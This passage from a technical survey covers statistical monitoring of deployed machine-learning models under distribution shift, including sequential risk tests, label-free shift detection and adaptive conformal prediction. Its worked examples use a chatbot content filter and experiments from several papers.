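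The false alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately. With 100 safe thresholds and a false alarm rate of 10%, an operator should expect up to ten false alarms over the life of the system. An operator who switches to another unflagged threshold whenever the monitor flags the current one therefore has no overall guarantee, unless the monitor corrects for the number of thresholds. Timans and colleagues leave this correction to future work. A threshold may also be unflagged only because the monitor has not yet gathered enough evidence against it.

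### Photographs, satellite images and ship turbines

Timans and colleagues tested the monitor on three kinds of stream, with ε and δ both set to 0.1. In each stream, the true label arrived immediately after every decision.

In the first, a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset had to flag outliers, which were images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The system flagged an image if the network's uncertainty about it exceeded a threshold. Both missed outliers and wrongly flagged photographs counted as errors. In the main test, the share of outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. No threshold was safe throughout, because a low one flags too many ordinary photographs and a high one misses too many outliers.

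The second stream used the satellite images from Yao and colleagues' tests of aging models. A classifier trained on images from 2002 to 2012 returned a set of possible land uses for each image from 2013 to 2017, and a set counted as an error if it did not include the true land use. The stream had 365 steps per year. The error rate fell slightly in the second year before rising sharply.

In the third, a model predicted compressor wear in a ship's gas turbine and gave a range of values for each prediction. Its training data came from the compressor's early, healthy state, and its errors increased as the wear got worse.

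The table compares the wealth process, using adaptive bets, with a plain running average that raises an alarm when the average logged loss exceeds 10%. The columns headed "too many false alarms" show the percentage of thresholds at which a monitor raised a false alarm in more than 10% of 50 runs.

| Stream | Window (steps) | Running average: mean delay (steps) | Running average: too many false alarms | Wealth process: mean delay (steps) | Wealth process: too many false alarms |
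|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with more and more outliers | None | 408 | 4% | 563 | 0% |
| Photographs with more and more outliers | 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| Satellite images | None | 166 | 2% | 262 | 0% |
| Satellite images | 365 | 137 | 3% | 239 | 0% |
| Ship turbine | None | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 | 0% |
| Ship turbine | 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 | 0% |

Windows made both monitors faster, especially on the turbine data, where the compressor stayed healthy for a long time. For the running average, the 50-step window also caused many more false alarms. The 77-step figure understates this monitor's delay, because an alarm before the violation counts as a negative delay. On a stream with no shift, the same monitor had a mean delay of −102 steps.

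The wealth process raised no false alarms in any of the reported settings, although the guarantee allowed them in up to 10% of runs. It may therefore be more conservative than necessary. A third monitor, similar to the bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use, also avoided false alarms on the photographs but took 833 steps on average to detect a violation with the 50-step window.

The wealth process had less of an advantage when labels were plentiful. With 50 labelled photographs per step and the same window, the running average stayed within its false alarm limit at every threshold, and its mean delay was 74 steps, compared with 131 for the wealth process. An operator could not have relied on this in advance, because the running average has no guarantee against false alarms. When outliers suddenly replaced all the ordinary photographs near the start of the stream, the wealth process was faster,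 with a delay of about 90 steps compared with 104 for the running average. Most of each delay probably came from a rule that prevented any monitor from raising an alarm in the first 100 steps.

### Why the test cannot certify safety under shift

If the distribution is fixed, the gambler can bet the other way and collect evidence that the system is safe. H_0 is now that the risk R_0 is above ε, and each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(ε − z_t). With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and an error by 0.55. If the risk is 5%, the wealth reaches 10 after about 140 steps. If the risk were above 10%, the probability of ever reaching 10 would be at most 10%. So once the wealth reaches 10, the operator can accept the threshold permanently, with 90% confidence.

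Under shift, the corresponding H_0 would be that the risk is above ε at some step, past or future. A stream might have a risk of 5% for 1,000 steps and 100% afterwards. H_0 is true of this stream, but the reversed wealth would very probably reach 10 long before step 1,000, and the monitor would certify a system that later fails. Ville's inequality does not prevent this, because the game favors the gambler throughout the first 1,000 steps.

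The reversed bet is valid against a weaker hypothesis, that the risk has been above ε at every step so far, but rejecting it shows only that the risk was within the limit at least once. The original bet can establish something useful from past data alone, because a single violation makes "the risk has never been above ε" false.

### Missed violations and late alarms

A violation can end before the gambler has won enough to raise an alarm. Suppose the filter makes two errors in five messages and then returns to a risk of 5%. With a bet of 2, the wealth rises from 1 to about 4, then typically falls back below 1 within nine steps, so there is no alarm.

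Longer violations can also go undetected if they are intermittent. In the earlier example of a filter that alternates between 800 steps at 5% and 200 steps at 25%, a gambler who always bets 2 loses far more in each period at 5% than they win back during the next violation, so the alarm would probably never sound. If new gamblers start at every step with the shares from Liu, Prinster and Orabona, the alarm should sound about 150 steps into the first violation.

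Timans and colleagues prove that an alarm is certain to come eventually if the risk exceeds the limit at all but a finite number of steps. However, their proof assumes small bets. With a fixed bet of 2 and a risk of 15%, the wealth tends to shrink for as long as the violation lasts.

Their formula for the delay is also approximate. If the risk jumps after T quiet steps and then stays above ε by an amount μ, the worst-case delay is roughly proportional to

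(ln(1/δ) + T) / (λμ).

The formula correctly implies that late and slight violations take longer to detect. But its derivation replaces ln(1 + x) with x, which is accurate only for small bets. Assuming a proportionality constant of 1, the formula gives 5.8 steps for a bet of 2, a risk of 30% and no quiet period, while the calculation with exact logarithms gave 15.

Even a correct alarm indicates only that the risk was above the limit at some earlier step, not when or why this happened or whether it is still happening. For example, if the company lifts its ban on lock-picking questions the day before the alarm, the filter's risk will already be back to its old level when the staff begin to investigate. They have to label new messages to find out whether the risk is still above the limit.

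## Detecting a risk violation with few, late or no labels

The monitors in the previous section receive the true label of every case right after the model's decision, but few operators can provide this. A lender may learn only years later whether a borrower repaid, and a chatbot company can pay people to check only a small share of its messages. Without labels, the operator must infer how often the model is wrong from its inputs and outputs alone.

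### What inputs cannot reveal

The ban on questions about picking locks raised the filter's risk from 3.8% to 13.4% without changing the messages or their scores. Everything a monitor without labels can record therefore has the same distribution as it would without the ban, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. Without the ban, any alarm would be false, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of at most 10% detects the ban with a probability of at most 10%, however many messages it examines.

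This applies to any monitor that uses only inputs, predictions and confidence scores. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDemon*, likewise point out that nobody can detect drift that occurs only in P(y|x) without labels. To monitor risk without labels, an operator has to assume something about how errors relate to inputs. For example, one of the two corrections described earlier assumes a pure covariate shift, and the other assumes a pure label shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) also assumes a label shift, to detect changes quickly in an unlabeled stream.

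### Tests that compare inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. These tests work poorly on raw images, which have too many pixels, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) first reduced each image to a few numbers. The paper compared several ways of doing this on handwritten digits and small photographs, with changes such as added noise, rotated images and missing classes.

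The best method used the probabilities that an ordinary classifier assigns to each class. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that probability in the old and new images. A Bonferroni correction adjusts for the number of classes. The table shows how often this method detected a shift at the 5% significance level.

| Size of the shift | 10 new images | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
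|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Such a test can show that the inputs have changed without any assumption about errors. But to treat its result as a warning about risk, the operator must assume that changes in the inputs and changes in the risk occur together, and they often don't. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and then applied it to photographs taken from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test even found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

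Conversely, the test cannot detect the lock-picking ban, because the inputs did not change. It can also miss a change in the inputs that disappears when the images are reduced to a few numbers.

To separate harmful shifts from benign ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to tell old images from new ones, then checked the original model's accuracy on the images that looked most clearly new. This requires true labels, but only for a small fraction of the images, and the method helps only if the model's new errors are on inputs that look new.

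### Learning to predict the model's errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, monitor errors instead of inputs. Before deployment, they train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the first model's error from an input. They use labelled source cases to choose a threshold for the predicted error, and flag every case above it. The estimator's predictions can be inaccurate as long as they usually rank large errors above small ones.

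If each decision is simply right or wrong, the error rate is

error rate = share flagged − false flags + missed errors,

where false flags are flagged cases that the model got right, and missed errors are errors that the estimator did not flag, both as shares of all cases. After deployment, only the share flagged is observable. Amoukou and colleagues leave out the missed errors, which can only make the result lower, and replace the unknown share of false flags with its value in the source data. This gives

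error rate ≥ share flagged − false flags under P_0.

The bound holds if false flags are, on average, no more common after deployment than before. The monitor tracks it with the same kind of lower bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for labelled losses, so under this assumption the monitor also controls the false alarm rate.

Suppose the estimator flags 2% of the first chatbot's messages, all of them hard ones. The filter gets most of these wrong (1.6% of all messages) and the rest right (0.4%). The filter's risk is 3.8%, so the estimator misses its errors on the other 2.2% of messages. Now the chatbot becomes popular with teenagers, and half of the messages are hard. The estimator then flags 10% of messages, and the bound is 10% − 0.4%, or 9.6%, close to the true risk of 11%.

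If instead a news story leads many users to send odd but harmless messages, false flags may rise to 8% even though the filter handles these messages correctly. The bound is then about 9%, although the true risk has not risen. After the lock-picking ban, the share flagged stays at 2%, so the bound is 1.6% when the risk is 13.4%. The assumption holds in this case and the bound is valid, but the violation triggers no alarm. An operator can therefore still miss violations when the assumption holds, because it only guards against false alarms.

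Amoukou and colleagues tested their monitor on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, after withholding some groups of cases from training and gradually reintroducing them. They used a more sensitive version that compares the bound with the source rate of flagged errors (1.6% in the example) instead of the whole source risk. It detected 83% of the shifts that were harmful according to the same test run on true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Treating the predicted errors as real ones detected 67% of these shifts, with 41% of alarms false.

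The results were weaker on natural shifts. For models that predict income from US census data, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts between states and years, and 2% of its alarms were false. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and income differs between places, which may explain some of the misses. Across both sets of experiments, the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the false-flag rate was often less than one percentage point too high, but an operator without labels can't tell whether the excess is that small.

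### Monitoring a model that changes during use

In test-time adaptation, a model keeps updating itself on new inputs without labels, for example by adjusting its parameters to make its predictions more confident. This can preserve accuracy under shift, but it can also make the model give the same answer to every input. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* describes a monitor for such models. It flags a case if the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer, is above a threshold, so it doesn't need a separate error estimator.

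A fixed threshold would soon become useless if the updates made the model more confident about everything. So after each update, the monitor runs the updated model on the same 1,000 labelled source cases and chooses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

The bound is the same as before, but it now rests on a weaker assumption:

average false flags ≤ false flags under P_0 + average missed errors.

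For decisions that are either right or wrong, this weaker condition holds exactly when the bound is valid, which follows from the formula for the error rate. The influx of teenagers raises false flags from 0.4% to 2%, which violates the assumption of Amoukou and colleagues. But the weaker condition holds, because missed errors are now 3% and 2% is less than 0.4% + 3%.

With heavily corrupted photographs and a tolerance of five percentage points, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on uncorrupted photographs, or on satellite images where the risk rose but stayed within the limit. It also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by making the updates far too large.

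The monitor did not work for every model. When a method adapted only the last layer, the model's uncertainty varied too little between cases, and the alarm failed under severe shift until the researchers replaced uncertainty with another measure. For a model that did not adapt, the assumption failed throughout the stream of heavily corrupted photographs. Checking the assumption requires labels from the new stream, and this kind of monitor is meant to work without them.

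### Correcting synthetic labels with a few true ones

A small number of true labels can remove the need for such an assumption. Zhang and colleagues combine them with synthetic labels, which another model supplies cheaply for many cases. At each step, their prediction-powered monitor does the following:

1. It takes a few cases with true labels and many without, all drawn from P_t.
2. The other model gives every case a synthetic label.
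3. The monitor calculates the deployed model's average loss on the unlabelled cases, as if the synthetic labels were true.
4. On the labelled cases, it calculates the average loss twice, with the true labels and with the synthetic ones. The true average minus the synthetic average is the correction.
5. It adds the correction to the average from step 3.

To see why bad synthetic labels don't bias the result, let S_t be the expected loss when the synthetic labels are treated as true. The average in step 3 has the expected value S_t, and the correction has the expected value R_t − S_t. Their sum is

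S_t + (R_t − S_t) = R_t.

S_t cancels whatever its value, but the proof requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the same stream. If the staff label only messages that users have complained about, the correction describes only those messages.

Suppose the filter's true risk is 10%, and a language model provides synthetic labels for 1,000 messages. By these labels, the filter is wrong on 130 messages, or 13%. People and the model both label another 100 messages. On these, the filter makes 13 errors by the true labels and 16 by the synthetic ones, so the correction is −3 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 13% to 10%. The 100 true labels alone would have given 13%, because that sample happened to contain too many errors. This raised both counts equally, so it didn't affect their difference.

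If the true and synthetic labels disagree on 5% of messages about whether the filter erred, the estimate's standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the true labels alone. If the language model chose each label by tossing a coin, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be 6 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the synthetic losses by a weight, which they choose using only earlier data so that the estimate stays right on average. The best weight is 0 for the coin tosses. For the labels in the first example, it is about 0.62, which reduces the standard error to 2.1 points. Without synthetic labels, that precision would require more than 200 true labels instead of 100.

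After the lock-picking ban, a language model that still applies the old policy would label those questions the same way as the filter. The synthetic risk would not change, so the entire rise of 9.6 points would appear in the correction. The monitor can still detect the ban, but the unlabelled messages don't help it do so sooner.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. They compared their monitor with one that uses only the true labels, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's does. The table gives approximate times in steps.

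| Task | Running risk passes its limit | Alarm with synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model answering questions that become harder | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The gains are modest, partly because both monitors track the running risk and need evidence from many steps. Better synthetic labels helped more. In the language model task, the average time to an alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The uncertainty monitor from the previous subsection raised no alarm during the photograph task, but it was designed for models that adapt, and the model in this task did not.

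The deployed model can also supply the synthetic labels itself if the loss accounts for the model's confidence. In another test on photographs, this moved the alarm from step 790 to step 760. Zhang and colleagues also used this method on a simulated radio link, where a receiver decodes signals while transmission conditions drift. The sender regularly transmits a symbol the receiver already knows, which serves as a true label, while the ordinary data symbols are unlabelled. The alarm again came earlier on average than with the known symbols alone.

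If true labels arrive only at every tenth step, for example, there is no correction for the nine steps in between. Zhang and colleagues use the uncertainty-based bound for those steps, so they again rely on its assumption there.

### How many cases pass before a late label

When labels arrive late, even a monitor that gets all of them sees the stream as it was one label delay ago. If the delay is D steps, the newest label at time t belongs to case t − D. After a violation starts, D more cases pass before the first label that could reveal it arrives. The monitor then needs enough labels to rule out chance, so

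cases before the alarm ≈ D + (labels needed / share of cases labelled).

Suppose the filter handles 1,000 messages a day, staff label a random 1% of them, and each label takes three days to arrive. The risk then jumps to 30%. The gambler with a fixed bet of 2 needs about 15 labels to raise an alarm if there was no quiet period before the jump. Getting 15 labels takes about 1,500 messages, and another 3,000 arrive during the three-day delay, so the alarm comes about 4,500 messages after the jump. The expected number of errors in that time is about 1,350. Labelling 2% of messages instead of 1% would bring the alarm forward by about 750 messages, while halving the delay would bring it forward by 1,500.

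A violation that lasts two days is over before the first relevant label arrives. Repairs are also slow to confirm, because for three days after staff replace the model, the incoming labels still apply to the old model's predictions.

Synthetic labels are available immediately, but the correction for their errors depends on true labels, which arrive three days later. An operator can wait for the true labels and get an estimate that is three days old, or add the latest available correction to today's synthetic average. The second estimate is unbiased only if the average effect of the synthetic labels' errors has stayed the same, and a concept shift can change that effect suddenly.

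Delays that depend on the outcome create a further bias. A lender learns of a default when it happens but can confirm full repayment only when the last payment arrives. The first labels for a new group of loans are therefore nearly all defaults. Averaging these labels as they arrive would greatly exaggerate the risk, so the lender has to wait until every loan in the group has had the same time to default.

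### Spending a limited labelling budget

With a limited budget, an operator must decide when to request labels. Ginart and colleagues compared two simple policies in 2022. One is to label a batch of cases at regular intervals. The other is to label a batch only when a test on the inputs detects a change. The second policy saves labels if the test is reliable, but can leave a failing model unchecked indefinitely if it isn't.

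The paper's own method, MLDemon, starts by requesting batches of labels at regular intervals. After each batch, it fits a straight line relating the change in accuracy to the change in the inputs. It lengthens the interval only if the line has predicted changes in accuracy well. On streams of emails, weather records and photographs of faces, MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than the regular policy to monitor accuracy equally well. On the weather data, the inputs predicted accuracy poorly, so MLDemon behaved like the regular policy. In the face data, the share of people wearing masks rose slowly and then sharply, and the policy that waited for a signal missed the slow rise.

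Ginart and colleagues assume that the distribution moves by at most Δ per step in total variation distance, since no labelling policy can guarantee a good estimate at every step without some such limit. Estimating accuracy to within ε takes roughly 1/ε² labels, and the estimate stays good for roughly ε/Δ steps. The required share of labelled cases is therefore about

(1/ε²) / (ε/Δ) = Δ/ε³.

They prove that no policy can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If Δ is 0.00001 and ε is five percentage points, the operator needs about 400 labels for every 5,000 messages, or 8%. Halving ε raises this to 64%. An operator who only wants to know whether the risk is above a limit can often use fewer labels, because a rough estimate is enough when the risk is far from the limit.

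If the distribution can jump, the timing of the labels matters too. If 400 labels come in one batch every 5,000 messages, a jump just after a batch is followed by 4,600 messages without labels. Spreading the same 400 labels evenly gives one label per 12.5 messages, so the gambler has 15 labels about 190 messages after the jump.

The choice of messages to label matters as much as the timing. Labelling only the filter's low-confidence messages would find many errors, but it would overstate the risk and miss the lock-picking questions, which the filter classifies with high confidence. A compromise is to label each low-confidence message with probability 50% and every other message with probability 5%, then multiply their losses by 2 and 20 respectively. The average loss over all messages, counting unlabelled ones as 0, is then an unbiased estimate of the risk.

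MLDemon is designed for labels that arrive instantly. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) allows for a delay and does not limit the speed of the drift. The method labels a random sample of cases from a recent window and computes an upper bound on the average loss in that window. Signals from the inputs help determine how many labels to buy, but the bound's validity does not depend on them. If these signals miss a concept shift, the sample may be small and the bound loose, but the sample still includes cases affected by the shift in proportion to their share of the window.

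With an observed error rate of 5%, the upper bound from a single check is 13.7% for 200 cases and 8.9% for 1,000. Repeated checks require wider margins. Lamaakal and colleagues don't need to assume a limit on drift because they bound the average over a past window. Like the running risk, this average can stay low after a recent jump in risk.

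## Guarantees on the long-run average under any shift

The monitors in the last two sections warn the operator when a model's losses are too high. The operator can also use each new label to adjust the model's output. These adjustments can keep the average error over a long run close to a chosen target on any stream. They cannot bound the risk at the next step, because past data never rule out a sudden change for the worse. The model must be able to return a set of possible answers, so that the operator can make errors rarer by enlarging the set.

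### Prediction sets and coverage

A prediction set is a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses or a range of prices. It covers a case if it contains the true label, and misses it otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases covered. To build the sets, developers choose a score that measures how badly a candidate label fits the model's prediction, such as the distance between a candidate price and the predicted price. The set includes every candidate whose score is at or below a cutoff.

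Conformal prediction takes the cutoff from calibration data. With 99 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set covers it with 90% probability. A shift invalidates this argument. Weighting the calibration cases can help if the developers know enough about the shift, as the next section explains. For arbitrary, unknown shifts, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to a weaker guarantee of average coverage over the stream.

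### A correction after every hit or miss

The method behind this guarantee is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let α be the target miss rate, for example 10%. Ordinary conformal prediction would always use the score that 90% of calibration scores don't exceed. ACI replaces 90% with 1 − α_t, where α_t changes after every label:

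α_(t+1) = α_t + γ (α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. If γ is 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger, while a hit raises it by 0.0005 and makes the next set slightly smaller. Nine hits therefore cancel out one miss. The set contains every possible label if α_t falls below 0, and is empty if α_t rises above 1.

The proof that the average miss rate approaches α has three steps:

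1. α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0, the set contains every label, so the result is a hit and α_t rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the result is a miss and α_t falls. One update moves α_t by less than γ, so it can't pass either 0 or 1 by more than that.
2. When one adds up the first T updates, all the intermediate values of α_t cancel. This leaves α_(T+1) − α_1 = γ × (αT − number of misses).
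3. Dividing by γT shows that the average miss rate differs from α by |α_(T+1) − α_1| / (γT). Step 1 limits how large this can be.

The result is

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

If α and α_1 are both 10% and γ is 0.005, the bound after 10,000 steps is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points. The proof doesn't involve a distribution, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses every label after seeing the set.

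The same proof gives a tighter limit on excess misses, which matter more for safety. Since α_t starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.005, the number of misses can exceed a tenth of the cases by at most 0.105/0.005, or 21. After 10,000 steps, the miss rate is therefore at most 10.2%, although it could be as low as 8.2%. A larger step size tightens both limits but makes the set sizes fluctuate more.

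### Share prices in a financial crisis

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of stock market volatility, measured as the square of each day's relative price change. Every day, they refitted a standard volatility model to the previous 1,250 trading days, or about five years. They aimed for 90% coverage and compared ACI with a version that kept α_t fixed at 10%. They measured local coverage by averaging over periods of 500 trading days.

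They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four on which the fixed method's coverage moved far from 90%, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, ACI's local coverage varied no more than one would expect if misses occurred independently with a probability of 10%. ACI also performed well on the other eight.

This success depended on the choice of score. Gibbs and Candès divided each forecast error by the forecast itself, which made scores from calm and turbulent periods comparable. When they used the raw error instead, ACI's local coverage varied much more. The long-run guarantee was the same for both scores, so it can't explain the good local coverage.

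### Rolling risk control

ACI controls only how often the sets miss. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended it to other bounded losses and named the result rolling risk control. It adjusts a setting θ, where a higher θ gives larger sets:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + γ (loss_t − r),

where r is the target risk. The updates add up as before, and the average loss differs from r by at most a constant divided by T. To keep θ within limits, the proof requires that the loss be below r in every case once θ is high enough, and above r in every case once θ is low enough. The first condition is sufficient for an operator who only wants to prevent the average loss from exceeding r.

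For the chatbot filter, θ could be its strictness. If the loss counts only missed attacks, the condition holds, because a filter that blocks everything misses none. If the loss also counts needless blocks, the strictest filter is wrong about every harmless message. Once the rate of needless blocks alone exceeds the target, each one makes the filter stricter, which causes more needless blocks. Eventually the filter blocks everything, and if 90% of messages are harmless, its error rate is 90%.

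Timans and colleagues note that such a setting is not always available. They interpret rolling risk control as related to their own test. Both add up the amounts by which losses exceed the limit, but rolling risk control uses the total to adjust the model, while their test uses it to raise an alarm. The test therefore also works when turning up the setting sometimes increases the risk.

If the distribution is fixed, more data can compensate for a loss that doesn't fall steadily from one setting to the next. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyze a rule that picks the first setting whose calibration loss looks low enough. With 100 candidate settings, the last of which is safe, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. Under an unconstrained shift, adding old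 cases doesn't guarantee a smaller excess.

Feldman and colleagues tested rolling risk control on a model that estimates the distance to the object at each pixel of a road image. The model gave a range of distances for each pixel, and the loss was the share of pixels whose range missed the true distance. With a target loss of 20%, the ranges contained the true distance for an average of 80.00% of pixels over 2,000 images. However, the average range was 18 meters wide, so the estimates were imprecise even though they met the target.

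The misses were also unevenly distributed. In about 17% of images, coverage in the central part was no more than 60%. Feldman and colleagues then added a second setting that responded to these central failures, with a target of 10% of images. The failures fell to 9.9% of images, and overall coverage rose to about 85.6%.

### A bad week and useless sets

An average can be close to its target even if most of the errors happen in a single week. Suppose a hospital's model handles 16 scans a day, and ACI starts with α_1 = 0.1 and a step size of 0.005. For 50 days the scans are easy and every set covers the true diagnosis. After these 800 scans, α_t has risen to 0.5 and the sets are small. Then a new scanner raises every score above all the calibration scores. It takes 112 misses to bring α_t below 0, so every set misses for a week. The miss rate over the whole 57 days is only 12.3%, and the excess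 misses stay within the limit of 21.

If the scores stay high and nobody updates the calibration data, ACI settles into a cycle. It returns every possible diagnosis about nine times in a row, until α_t is back at 0, and then misses once. The average miss rate approaches 10%, but the sets no longer help the doctors.

A predictor could do this from the start without looking at any data, by returning every label nine times in ten and no label the tenth time. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call this "cheating" in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. They rule it out by requiring the correct coverage separately for each range of cutoffs, which the cheating predictor fails because its empty sets cover nothing. They also require correct coverage within groups of inputs that the operator chooses in advance, such as messages in each language. Their method achieves this on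 any stream, but coverage for each combination of group and cutoff range can deviate from the target by roughly 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of cases in that combination. For 100 cases, that is ten percentage points.

Feldman and colleagues found that misses clustered in real data too. They studied five streams, including electricity prices and road traffic, and counted at each step how many misses had just occurred in a row. If misses were independent and had a probability of 10%, this count would average 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or 1/9. Under rolling risk control with a 90% coverage target, the average was higher. When they used the count as the loss, its average fell to 1/9 and coverage still met its target.

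These updates also require labels. Gibbs and Candès left open how to handle labels that arrive late or in large batches. If every new score is above the calibration scores from the start, ACI misses 23 times before α_t falls below 0, or 123 times if labels arrive 100 cases late. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) considers an operator who can request only some of the labels. Against an adversary, the best use of a fixed budget is to request each label with the same probability, although requesting more labels for difficult inputs may help in practice.

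### Smaller steps on a stable stream

ACI keeps adjusting to chance hits and misses even if the distribution never changes. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) study a version that adjusts the cutoff directly, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit. They prove that with a constant step size, the sets are empty infinitely often and contain every label infinitely often, even when the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Roughly, this happens because a long enough run of hits or misses will eventually occur by chance.

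Their remedy is to shrink the steps over time, for example in proportion to 1/t^0.6. On a stable stream, the cutoff then converges to the correct value, and the coverage of each new set approaches 90%. The long-run guarantee still holds on any stream, but it is weaker. For scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 1/t^0.6, the average miss rate is within 5 percentage points of its target after 10,000 steps and within 0.8 points after a million. With a constant step size of 0.005, the limits are 2 points and 0.02 points.

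A small step size also delays the response to a shift. After a million time steps, raising the cutoff by 0.1 takes about 440 misses in a row, compared with 23 with the constant step size. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow the operator to increase the step size again after a suspected shift. The average still converges to its target if these resets are rare enough and the step size doesn't shrink too quickly between them.

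Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how tight a long-run guarantee can be before it makes the sets worse on a stable stream. An ideal predictor misses each case with a probability of exactly 10%, but after a million cases its number of misses typically differs from 100,000 by about 300, by chance. With the constant step size of 0.005, the difference can never exceed 201, so the method must sometimes force a hit or a miss that the ideal predictor would not have made. Gui and colleagues prove that a guarantee over T cases makes the sets essentially no worse if the permitted deviation in the average shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Tighter guarantees make the sets worse by an amount that grows with T.

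Gui and colleagues' own method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the next result could break the guarantee. It then returns every label to force a hit, or no label to force a miss. In simulations of 250,000 steps on a stable stream, it stayed closer to the ideal predictor than ACI with shrinking steps did under the same guarantee. Under a lasting shift, however, its interventions would make it resemble the cheating predictor. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the distribution drifts.

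### Regret and the best fixed setting

Online learning, the study of methods that learn from one case at a time, offers a way to penalize useless sets. It compares a method with the best fixed alternative that one could have chosen after seeing the whole stream:

regret = total loss of the method − total loss of the best fixed setting.

For prediction sets with a 90% target, the setting is the cutoff. The usual loss is 0.9 times the shortfall if the cutoff is below the true label's score, and 0.1 times the excess if it is above. The best fixed cutoff for this loss covers about 90% of the stream.

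The version of ACI that adjusts the cutoff takes a step down the slope of this loss after each label, with step size γ. If scores lie between 0 and D, its regret on any stream is at most proportional to D²/γ + γT. The first term reflects the time small steps take to reach a good cutoff, and the second reflects how far large steps overshoot it. With γ equal to D/√T, the bound is proportional to D√T, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero as T grows.

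The cheating predictor has much higher regret. Suppose that every true label has a score of 1 and the highest possible score is 100. A cutoff of 100 gives a loss of 0.1 × 99, or 9.9, and a cutoff of 0 gives a loss of 0.9. The predictor uses the cutoff of 100 nine times in ten and the cutoff of 0 otherwise, so its average loss is 9 per step, while a fixed cutoff of 1 has zero loss.

However, the best fixed setting may itself be bad. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stream where the true label's score is 1 in the first half and 100 in the second. The best fixed cutoff is 100, because the loss penalizes falling short nine times as heavily as overshooting. A method that used 100 throughout would have zero regret, even though its cutoff would be 100 times too high in the first half. The same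 problem arises when a system gives a single answer per case. If questions about picking locks make up 10% of messages and a company bans them halfway through the stream, any fixed filter gets them wrong in one half or the other. Its average error rate is therefore at least 5%, and low regret can't guarantee a lower one.

### Shorter intervals and changing comparisons

One response is to also require low regret within every shorter interval. This would rule out using a cutoff of 100 throughout the first half of the example with scores of 1 and 100. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, achieve this for intervals of one chosen length. They run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have done well recently. This also addresses a weakness of the original ACI, whose best step size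 depends on how fast the distribution changes, which the operator doesn't know.

Bhatnagar and colleagues cover all interval lengths at once. Their method starts a new learner at every step, gives each a limited lifetime, and combines the cutoffs of those still active. Over an interval of k steps, the regret is roughly proportional to √k, so the average regret per step is roughly proportional to 1/√k and can be much larger over a bad week than over a bad year.

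Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that low regret does not guarantee the right coverage either, so they prove a separate coverage bound. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) links regret to coverage for streams that give the learner only partial feedback. With the loss defined in that paper, any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero also reaches at least the target coverage in the long run.

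Dynamic regret is a stricter standard that compares the method with a predictor that can change whenever the stream does. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use an ideal predictor with exactly 90% coverage at every step and add up the gaps between 90% and the method's actual probability of covering each case. The cheating predictor has exactly 90% coverage in the long run, but its gap is 10 points nine times in ten and 90 points the tenth time, an average of 18 points.

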